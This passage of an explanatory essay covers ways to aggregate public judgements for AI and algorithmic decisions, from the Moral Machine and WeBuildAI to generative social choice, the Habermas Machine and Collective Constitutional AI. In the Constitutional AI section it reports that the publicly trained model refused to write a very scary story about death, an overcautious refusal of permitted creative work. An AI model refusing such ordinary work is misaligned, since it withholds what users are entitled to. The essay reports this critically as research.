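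The website's format could create such a bias because it leaves out options that people might want. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore sex and profession cannot vote for that rule. She can only answer as if these things did not matter to her, and other people's weights on them still enter the average. Noothigattu and colleagues agree that the choice of features is contentious and that the dilemmas omit probabilities and degrees of harm. They intend the vote as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They also suggest that designers could add ethical principles over time and let the vote decide whatever the principles leave open. A ban on considering sex could be added this way, though someone other than the voters would have to impose it.

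The website's purpose was to study how people make ethical decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised that they could also use its data to automate those decisions. The visitors had not agreed to let their answers govern cars. Someone who answers a questionnaire has not authorised anyone to vote on her behalf, even if the prediction of her vote is correct.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

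A more modest use of public judgements is to settle only the cases that an accepted rule leaves open. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for swaps that give the most patients a kidney, but several sets of swaps can tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke such ties with the judgements of 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared eight simplified types of patient.

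As Noothigattu and colleagues explain, the method gives each type of patient a weight. The ratio between two types' weights equals the ratio between the chances that a random person prefers each one. If 90 per cent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as large. Among sets of swaps that treat the same number of patients, the algorithm picks the one with the largest total weight. They object that 90 per cent agreement does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society.

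The difference can change who gets a kidney. Suppose young, middle-aged and old patients have weights of 9, 3 and 1. One set of swaps treats a young patient and two old ones, for a total of 11. Another treats three middle-aged patients, for a total of 9, so the first set is chosen. If society actually valued the three types at 5, 3 and 1, the totals would be 7 and 9, and the second set should be chosen. Everyone could rank the three types in the same order in both cases.

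All the workers' answers go into one set of weights, much as raters' picks go into one reward model, so this system involves no voting. Its advantage is that bad weights can never reduce the number of transplants, though they can still affect which patients receive one.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants a far larger part in building the models that would vote for them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each handling more than a hundred donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors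 tend to be in wealthier areas, so it can also direct food away from the people who need it most.

The project ran for a year and produced 23 individual models: three for the staff who oversaw the matching, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. All participants except the staff had replied to an email the charity sent to its contacts. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know little about how the deliveries work and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

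Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two randomly generated recipients while thinking aloud. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate, time since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers took these factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, which partly answers the complaint that such exercises leave out what people care about. However, Lee and colleagues cite research in which some groups wanted tasks allocated at random, and participants cannot express that preference by choosing between two recipients.

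The researchers fitted the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used. In a second session, participants could write their own rule by assigning points to each factor. They then made 50 new comparisons to test both models. In a third session, each participant saw graphs of the two models without being told which was which. They reviewed the cases where the models' answers differed from each other or from their own, then chose one of the models. Of the fifteen people who got this far, ten chose the model fitted to their comparisons and five chose their written rule.

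Among the 14 participants with test results, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of the new answers on average and the written rules 78 per cent. The fitted models did best for an employee of a recipient organisation (94 per cent) and the two staff members tested (92 per cent each). One volunteer's model predicted only 56 per cent of her answers, little better than chance, while her written rule predicted 80 per cent. A good average can therefore hide a person whom the system barely represents, though the sample is too small to establish that volunteers are harder to predict.

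A common objection to learning from stated choices is that they are unstable, and the sessions supported this objection. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter only when writing a rule. A staff member gave priority to travel time when comparing recipients, but to income and poverty when writing a rule. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models. One man rejected a fitted model that predicted 90 per cent of his answers in favour of a rule that predicted 76 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions. If he was right about his own views, the rule represented him better even though it predicted fewer of his answers.

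Lee and colleagues respond to this instability by letting people revise their models until they feel the models represent them. This is a good response, but it is demanding for participants, who attended up to five sessions. Eight of the original group dropped out.

Lee and colleagues combined the models using the Borda count because it is fairly simple and tolerates errors in the predicted rankings. They weighted votes by role, as all but one participant thought they should. On average, participants assigned 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had nearly five times as much influence as a volunteer.

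Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of the charity's records.

| | Human dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
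| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have brought the Gini index down to 32, so equality alone is easy to achieve. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas without longer journeys. The simulation behind these results accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation could handle, but not for every constraint on a dispatcher, so some of the improvement might disappear in practice.

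Participants had far more control over their models than the Moral Machine's visitors did, which weakens the objection that a predicted vote is not consent. The system also left the final decision to a dispatcher, who saw the top twelve recipients, their Borda scores and how each group of stakeholders had ranked them. Nearly all participants welcomed this. In interviews they said that taking part had made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, though people who stay with a project for a year may be unusually favourable to it. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to income and food access. She also said she could not tell how carefully others had built their models. The clients had no models of their own to approve, and the dispatcher did not answer to them.

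### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions

Even good models make mistakes, so a designer wants a rule that usually gives the same result on predicted rankings as it would on people's true ones. Kahng and colleagues studied which rules do this, using the Mallows model of prediction errors. Under this model, each person has a true ranking, and the probability of any predicted ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A smaller φ means more accurate predictions.

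In this model, the system puts two options in the wrong order more often when a person ranks them close together. With φ = 0.8, for example, it correctly orders adjacent options 56 per cent of the time and options 14 places apart 90 per cent of the time.

Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If two options' true Borda scores, averaged over voters, differ by a large enough margin, the probability that the predictions reverse their order is at most ε^*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The probability of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as voters are added. ε can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller ε requires a larger margin. In their experiments, mistakes also quickly became rare as the margin grew, for every distribution of true preferences they tested.

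They also prove that a large family of other rules is not robust, including Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and every other rule that follows the majority on each pair of options whenever the majorities produce a complete ranking without cycles. In one example of how such rules can fail, a hundred people rank several hundred food organisations. Sixty rank A immediately above B, and forty rank B 14 places above A. With φ = 0.8, the system correctly predicts the votes of 56 per cent of the sixty and 90 per cent of the forty, so the expected result is about 37 predicted votes for A and 63 for B. The predictions reverse a 60 to 40 majority, and a larger electorate with the same proportions would make the reversal more certain.

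In the same example, B leads A by 500 Borda points on the true rankings, because the forty people each give B 14 points more than A, while the sixty each give A only one point more than B. The errors move an organisation up about as often as down, unless it is near the top or bottom of the list, so B's expected lead on the predicted rankings is also about 500. B therefore wins the Borda count with or without the errors, even though sixty of the hundred people prefer A. This robustness is a reason to use the Borda count only if one would be content with its result in a real election.

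The proof also assumes that the system's mistakes about one person are independent of its mistakes about another. That is a reasonable approximation when each model learns only from one person's answers, but it may still fail if all the models lack the same information, such as which pantry has a working refrigerator.

### Language models as stand-in voters

The systems above describe every option by a short list of numbers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted sums of such numbers to chatbot answers as well as to kidneys, food donations and trolley problems, but a designer still has to find suitable features. A language model can instead read the options as text, along with whatever a person has said about her views, and predict which option she would prefer. The simulated jury that Conitzer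 and colleagues proposed for chatbots would need such predictions, as do some methods for selecting statements that represent a population.

Prediction errors are less likely to cancel out when one language model predicts everyone's vote. Suppose 60 of a hundred people prefer option A to option B, and the model predicts each person's choice correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, A gets 58 predicted votes on average and keeps its majority about 99 per cent of the time. But suppose the model predicts all of B's supporters correctly and mistakes 12 of A's supporters for B's, perhaps because they express themselves in a way that was rare in its training data. Its accuracy is still 88 per cent, but B wins by 52 to 48. B would also win in a population of a million with the same proportions, because adding voters does not reduce an error that the predictions share.

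A developer who reports only how many individual votes a model predicts correctly therefore omits the more important figure. A better test is to hold real votes on a sample of decisions and compare the actual and predicted totals, both overall and for each group. Simulated personas cannot replace this test. Brodkey and colleagues, for instance, had a language model play 16 personas, so there were no real people's answers to compare with the model's.

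Language models also make the problem of consent harder. The food charity's models needed dozens of answers from each participant, so every voter had at least taken part. A language model can produce a vote for someone from a description of her age, job and country, without her knowledge. Defenders could reply that many decisions will never get a real vote, and that a rough prediction of people's views is better than ignoring them. This argument is more persuasive when those people can inspect and correct their predicted votes, as Lee and colleagues' participants could. Sending close results to real voters would also help, since a small prediction error is most likely to change the winner when the margin is narrow.

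## Selecting statements that represent a whole population

Predicting people's votes requires a list of options. That list exists when the choice is among kidney patients or food pantries, but not for many questions about AI. If a developer asks a hundred people how a chatbot should talk about politics, they will write a hundred different paragraphs, and most of them may prefer an answer that nobody wrote.

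The developer can look for a single text that everyone accepts, or for a slate, a short list of statements that together represent what people think. A slate shows which views people hold and roughly how common each one is, but someone still has to decide what the chatbot should do.

### What a group can claim

Suppose 60 people want the chatbot to stay neutral and 40 want it to give a frank opinion when asked. Five statements express the neutral view, N1 to N5, and the 60 approve of them all. Another five express the frank view, F1 to F5, and the 40 approve of all of those. If the developer picks the five most popular statements, it picks N1 to N5, with 60 approvals each, and none of them represents the other two fifths of the population.

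The same problem arises when voters elect a committee. In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for committees, called justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, a group of *n*/*k* people, here 20, is large enough to deserve a statement. If everyone in such a group approves of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the slate. A slate of N1 to N5 fails this test. A slate of N1 and F1 to F4 passes, even though it gives one statement to 60 people and four to the other 40.

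*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap with a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement on the slate has to represent an equal number of people, here 20, and a person counts as represented only by the statement assigned to her. N1 can then represent only 20 of the 60. The other 40 are assigned statements they reject, and any 20 of them can object that they all approve of N2. The only slates that satisfy the condition have three neutral statements and two frank ones.

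The full definition allows for ratings as well as approvals. A slate meets the condition if there is a balanced assignment of people to statements for which no group, alternative statement and rating level θ satisfy all of the following:

- the group contains at least *n*/*k* people
- everyone in the group would rate the alternative at θ or higher
- everyone in the group rates her assigned statement below θ

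The alternative can be any possible statement, even one that no participant has proposed. The condition protects only one member of each group, but it applies to every group of 20. So for any given statement, at most 19 of the people who would rate it θ or higher can end up with one they rate below θ.

Other versions of justified representation add up a person's ratings for everything on the slate. Suppose two statements have to represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate each of two vaguer statements 2. The vague pair gives each person a total of 4, while the specific pair gives her 3, so these versions require the vague pair. Balanced justified representation requires the specific pair, because each person is half the population and can claim a statement she rates 3. Fish and colleagues prefer this result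 because they want each person's view stated as exactly as possible.

A stronger rule would let a group object whenever all its members prefer some alternative, without a common level θ, but sometimes no slate can satisfy it. For example, two separate groups of three people might share a slate of three statements, so that two people are enough to claim a statement. Each group has its own statements A, B and C. One member rates A 2 and C 1, another rates B 2 and A 1, and the last rates C 2 and B 1. They rate everything else 0. One of the groups gets at most one statement. If it gets A, two of its members prefer B. If it gets B, two prefer C, and if it gets C, two prefer A, much as in Condorcet's cycle.

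### Writing statements and predicting ratings

Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh select from statements that participants have written and voted on. Fish and colleagues want to select from every possible statement, which no one could list. Their procedure relies on a language model to perform two tasks, which they call queries:

- The generative query takes a group of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.
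- The discriminative query takes one person and one statement, and returns the rating that person would give it.

The number *r* controls how broad the statement is. When *r* = 1, the statement only has to appeal strongly to one person. When *r* equals the group's size, even the least enthusiastic member has to find it acceptable.

For a hundred people and five statements, the first step is to request the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. The procedure adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside. It then repeats the step for the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20. A statement rated 6 out of 6 by exactly 20 people and 0 by the rest is therefore chosen before one that everyone rates 4. The last 20 people may have little in common, and the condition guarantees them nothing unless they could agree on something better.

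Fish and colleagues prove that with perfect answers to both queries, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose at least 20 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher. At the start of the round in which the procedure first sets one of them aside, they are all still waiting, so their statement's 20th-highest rating is at least θ. The statement the model returns is the best available, so its 20th-highest rating is also at least θ. It goes to the 20 people who like it most, so they all rate it at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group has no objection.

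The argument assumes that the model can consider everyone's opinions at once. Suppose it can consider only 16 of the hundred people at a time. There might be one statement that everybody likes and, for each set of 16 people, another that only those 16 like. Whichever 16 people the model considers, it may return the statement that only they like, since they rate it as highly as the popular one. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 without a statement they like. Fish and colleagues show that no procedure can avoid this, however many queries it makes.

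Real opinions are unlikely to be so fragmented. If there is a limit on how freely statements can single out arbitrary sets of people, the model only needs to read a random sample, whose size does not depend on the size of the population. This makes a national consultation possible in principle. But the proven bound on the sample size grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to ten multiplies it by at least 16.

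### Two trials with the public

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on chatbot personalisation in the 2023 version of their paper and on abortion in the current version. The two trials used different models and rating scales, so their headline figures are not comparable.

For the chatbot trial, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents whose age, sex and race matched the population. Participants wrote about how far a chatbot should adapt to its user, and GPT-4 answered the queries. A new sample of 100 people then rated the five resulting statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the total rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 75 said that their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

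The topic made this fairly easy. Four of the five statements stress privacy or users' control over their data, and the fifth is about truthfulness. That repetition is proportionate, since 72 of the original participants had raised privacy or control without prompting. Participants largely agreed before the procedure began. They had rated some example statements that GPT-4 wrote without seeing anyone's answers. One was that chatbots should always let people opt out of personalisation, and 49 of the 100 participants gave it the top rating, while only three said that it captured their view poorly or not at all. When people agree this much, many reasonable slates would do well. Among the seven people in the fresh sample whom the slate represented less well, four did not trust companies to honour privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all the data outweighed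 the risks. Neither group was large enough to be entitled to one of the five statements.

Abortion is a harder test because people disagree about it more sharply. A hundred US residents described their views at length and rated five example statements. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a scale with seven levels, most of them favourable, so that people who broadly agreed with a statement could still show how well it fitted their views. Of the 100 participants, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements. A baseline slate scored 78, so the proportional procedure can explain only a small part of the result.

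GPT-4o predicted ratings fairly well: when the researchers hid one of a participant's ratings, its prediction was off by 0.93 of a level on average. Writing the statements was harder. GPT-4o could draft a good text for a given group but had trouble identifying which people might agree, and GPT-4 had tended to write bland statements when given everyone's opinions at once. The researchers therefore use separate methods to find groups of like-minded people, have the model draft several statements, and keep the one with the best predicted ratings. Nobody can check whether a better statement exists, so the perfect generative query assumed in the proof remains an ideal.

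### What happens when the model is wrong

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the proof to imperfect queries and replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If 100 people share 100 words, each controls one, and 20 people who agree can combine theirs into a 20-word statement. Nobody has to decide in advance how many statements the slate will contain, and larger groups get more space.

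Their procedure starts at the highest rating and works down. At each level it looks for a statement that enough people would rate that highly to justify its length, and it moves down a level when it finds none. Suppose that predicted ratings are off by at most β levels, and that the written statement gets at least a share γ of the supporters that the best one would have, at a rating at most δ levels lower. Another number, μ, which is at most 1, accounts for the model's tendency to write less than the word limit permits. Boehmer and colleagues prove that a group may then have to be 1/(γμ) times as large as in the original guarantee to be sure of protection, and that the protected member's rating may fall short by 2β + δ levels.

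With β = 1, γ = 0.8, δ = 0 and μ = 1, a group needs 25 people to claim a statement that 20 could otherwise claim. At least one of them gets a statement within two levels of the one they could have agreed on, which is a weak guarantee on a six-level scale. β also has to cover the worst prediction, and GPT-4o's average error in the abortion trial was already close to one level. No algorithm can improve on the loss of 2β + δ in the worst case. But in simulations with artificial errors, the slates were much more proportional than the guarantee requires.

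Boehmer and colleagues built a version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person, and tested it on four existing datasets. Three each contained 80 reviews of a birth control drug or an obesity drug. The fourth came from 41 participants in a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements fitted them.

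| Method | Birth control (all ratings) | Birth control (extreme and middle ratings) | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Sort people into clusters, then write for each | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One request to GPT-4o, with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One request to GPT-4o, without anyone's text | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

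PROSE had the highest average every time, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Both exceptions concern the obesity drug, where a slate written without reading any reviews beat two of the methods that used them. Boehmer and colleagues also took a hundred alternative statements for each data set and counted how many a large enough group could have claimed. The share was 5 to 19 per cent for PROSE and 13 to 68 per cent for the other methods.

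GPT-4o, rather than people, produced all of these scores, using a more elaborate prompt than the one inside PROSE. The two sets of predictions correlate rather weakly, which makes it less likely that PROSE was in effect evaluated against its own predictions. The weak correlation also suggests that at least one set poorly predicts what people would have said.

### A single text: the Habermas Machine

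Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine to find one statement that a whole group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through communication. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 participants, who worked in groups of up to five. Nasipuri and colleagues used votes from the Habermas Machine to test reward models.

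Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements from these opinions, and a second, a personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the top candidates. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner. The system then drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, the members vote again, and finally they choose between the original and revised winners. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

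The voting rule is the Schulze method, which extends majority voting to cases where majorities form a cycle. It compares chains of majority victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the earlier example with a hundred people, 60 preferred A to B, 65 preferred B to C, and 70 preferred C to A. A's strongest chain to B is the direct victory, with a strength of 60. B's strongest chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 65, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 65 to 60, and wins.

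If there is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method elects it. So if three members of a group of five share a favourite, it always wins, and only the wording of the candidates can protect the other two. The method also belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found fragile when predicted rankings contain errors. The Habermas Machine has a partial safeguard, since real people rank and criticise the leading candidates afterwards.

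The researchers trained the models with 2,110 people in the UK, recruited online, among whom over-65s were underrepresented. They then compared the system's statements with those of people acting as mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a modest majority of participants, just over 56 per cent, preferred the AI statements. The system took seconds, while a human mediator took several minutes. Participants also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues report that groups were less divided after the process, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. They replicated these findings with a demographically representative UK sample.

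*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election. In the 2024 study, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the predicted rankings and voting rule mattered most. The reward model, though small and dated, predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

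These findings concern groups of five. With a thousand people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn, a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and it would be hard to check whether the system had invented some of the opinions behind them. They suggest splitting the thousand into a hundred tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements in groups of ten, and then combining the results. People could inspect every stage. But a 40 per cent minority spread evenly would have four of the ten seats at each table. If each table's statement followed its majority, the minority view could vanish at the first stage, and later stages would not recover it.

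*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler, Evans and colleagues agree that there may be less trust and empathy because participants in the experiments never talked to one another, though this can also make people more candid. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system also does not inform anyone about the issue.

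Faster mediation doesn't save participants much effort either. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, observes that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. A slate takes less effort, since they can state their views once.

### Choosing between them

A single text suits a decision that can have only one outcome. A chatbot cannot both stay neutral and give its opinion, so a developer who receives three statements for neutrality and two for frankness still has to choose or find a compromise. A slate is better when the aim is to learn what people think, or when the only text they would all endorse is too vague to be useful. All hundred people in the political example might accept "The chatbot should treat political questions with care", but this would not help an engineer decide what the chatbot should say.

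A developer could use a slate to test a proposed agreement. If people rate it nearly as highly as the statements written for their own groups, they have probably found real common ground. If they rate it much lower, it may only be hiding their disagreement. But a slate has its own bias, because it shows people divided into equal blocs, each with its favourite wording, and may leave out a compromise that most of them would accept as a second choice.

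In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the OpenAI programme that funded the chatbot trial and interviewed some of its ten teams. They found that the projects shared assumptions that were rarely stated, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Whether the method produces a slate or a single text, someone first chooses the question, and participants have no way to reject it.

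Both also depend on a language model to represent people accurately, and errors about a small group do more damage than errors about a large one. Suppose 80 of a hundred people share one view and 20 share another, so that the 20 are just enough to claim one of five statements. If the model misclassifies five of the 20 as supporters of the majority view, the procedure writes four statements for the majority and assigns 80 people to them. That leaves 15 people classified as minority supporters and five classified as majority supporters. The last statement has to suit all 20, so it is likely to be a compromise, and the minority's view disappears from the slate. If the model made five errors in the other direction, the majority would lose at most one of its four statements.

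Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or other languages, or who have trouble putting their views into words. A model can also write a statement for the right people but get their reasons wrong. On a slate, this may be worse than leaving those people out, because a reader who sees a statement labelled as theirs has little reason to ask them what they think.

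Participants could correct their own predicted ratings, as with predicted votes, and a new sample of people could check the finished statements, as in the chatbot trial. Fish and colleagues also suggest replacing each generative query with a round in which participants and language models propose statements and people vote on them. The result would be easier to trust, but the consultation would take far longer and could involve fewer people.

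## Turning public input into the rules a chatbot follows

A slate of statements has no effect on a chatbot until a developer trains a model on it or changes the rules its models are meant to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have each done one of these with input from about a thousand people. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. OpenAI had people rank chatbot answers, then used the results to revise the rules for its commercial models.

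### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic developed a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model does some of the work of human raters. The model receives a prompt, two possible answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that better fits the principle. These picks train a reward model, just as human picks do in RLHF. The list of principles is called the constitution. Anthropic's own 2023 constitution had 58 principles, some based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

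In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced this list with one from the public. Most of them worked at Anthropic or the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced too many useless answers. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure implies that the filter excluded at least two in five adults, since it required more than having heard of ChatGPT.

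Participants used a modified version of the Polis platform. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive." After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own, but they could not debate them with anyone. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

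### Consensus across groups

To keep the largest faction from writing most of the constitution, the researchers ranked statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first represents each participant as a point on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then sorts the points into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the product of its support in each group:

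GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*).

With more groups, the product has more terms. A pass counts against a statement because only "agree" votes raise its score.

Suppose one group contains 65 per cent of participants and the other 35 per cent. One statement has the support of 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller, or 88 per cent overall. Another has 86 per cent support in both groups. The second statement is slightly less popular overall but has a higher score, 0.74 compared with 0.69. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so only the second would have qualified.

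A statement needed far more than a majority to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. To reach 0.723, it needed support from at least 72.3 per cent of each group, or 85 per cent if both groups supported it equally. However, the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

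Most statements were uncontroversial, with a median score of 0.70. The formula excluded questions that divided the groups, even when both sides had many supporters. For example, it left out both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the constitution doesn't address that choice. One of Fish and colleagues' proportional slates could have included both statements.

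The scores were also imprecise. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, only about 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, an estimate of that group's support can easily be wrong by five percentage points. Since nearly half the statements scored above the cutoff and many were close to it, chance probably decided whether some of them qualified.

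### What the researchers decided

The formula ranked the statements, but Huang and colleagues made many other choices before and after the ranking. They describe these choices openly and published their data and code so that others could try alternatives.

| Step | What the researchers chose | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The public | US adults familiar with generative AI | People elsewhere use the models too |
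| Examples | 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | At least nine of the 21 ended up in the public constitution |
| Moderation | Kept 275 of 1,127 statements, some in new wording | This removed more statements than the vote did |
| Grouping | Polis's standard method, which found two groups | A finer division could protect smaller factions |
| Selection rule | Group-aware consensus | It favours agreement over proportional representation |
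| Cutoff | The top 95 distinct ideas, to match Anthropic's constitution | A longer list would include more disputed ideas |
| Merging | Combined similar statements by hand | Repeated ideas would otherwise have counted more |
| Wording | Turned each statement into an instruction for comparing answers | A ban can become a matter of degree |
| Weights | Counted every principle equally | People may care much more about some than others |

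Some of these choices had technical reasons. The researchers matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution because they had not modified their training method and thought it more likely to work on a text of similar density. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything. This was sensible for the experiment, but it meant the public could ask only for changes to how the model answers.

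The 21 opening statements probably had more influence than Huang and colleagues suggest. They argue that so few could hardly affect the result when 275 statements remained after moderation. But five of the seven opening statements taken from Anthropic's constitution appear in the public constitution, some merged with similar statements. The researchers found that the two constitutions share about half their concepts, and some of that overlap came from these opening statements.

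The rewording could also change what a rule required. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". Under the corresponding principle, the model should choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", so it still picks one when both are offensive.

Training then involved a second aggregation. In Constitutional AI, each comparison normally uses one principle drawn at random, and the reward model's input does not include it. The principle is therefore hidden context, so the reward model combines the 75 principles the public chose in roughly the way a Borda count would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. The public constitution contains principles favoring the most helpful, the most creative and the least scary response. The model trained on it refused to write a very scary story about death, although the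 participants had never voted on whether avoiding fear should outweigh helpfulness.

### How the two models differed

The public constitution emphasises objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does. It also more often asks for good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Some of its principles, such as "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", offer little guidance.

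Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human judgements of helpfulness that both models learned from. The constitutions therefore shaped only part of the training. The models' general abilities were almost identical: the public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the other. Human raters also noticed little difference. The largest gap, in the comparison about harm, corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of the time. The paper labels that score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

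The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. This suggests that the wording of a constitution affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the improvement depended on public involvement, since a list written by staff with the same emphasis on disability might have worked equally well.

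On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model said it had no view. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice any.

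None of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. A vote on principles gives the public influence only to the extent that the model follows them.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for outside experiments in democratic input to the rules for AI, one of which paid for Fish and colleagues' chatbot trial. It then began its own studies, which fed into its model specification, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), early results from pilots with around 1,000 people "directly informed some modifications" to the February 2025 version.

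That August, OpenAI published a larger exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), which surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could write in their native language. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and wrote criteria of their own.

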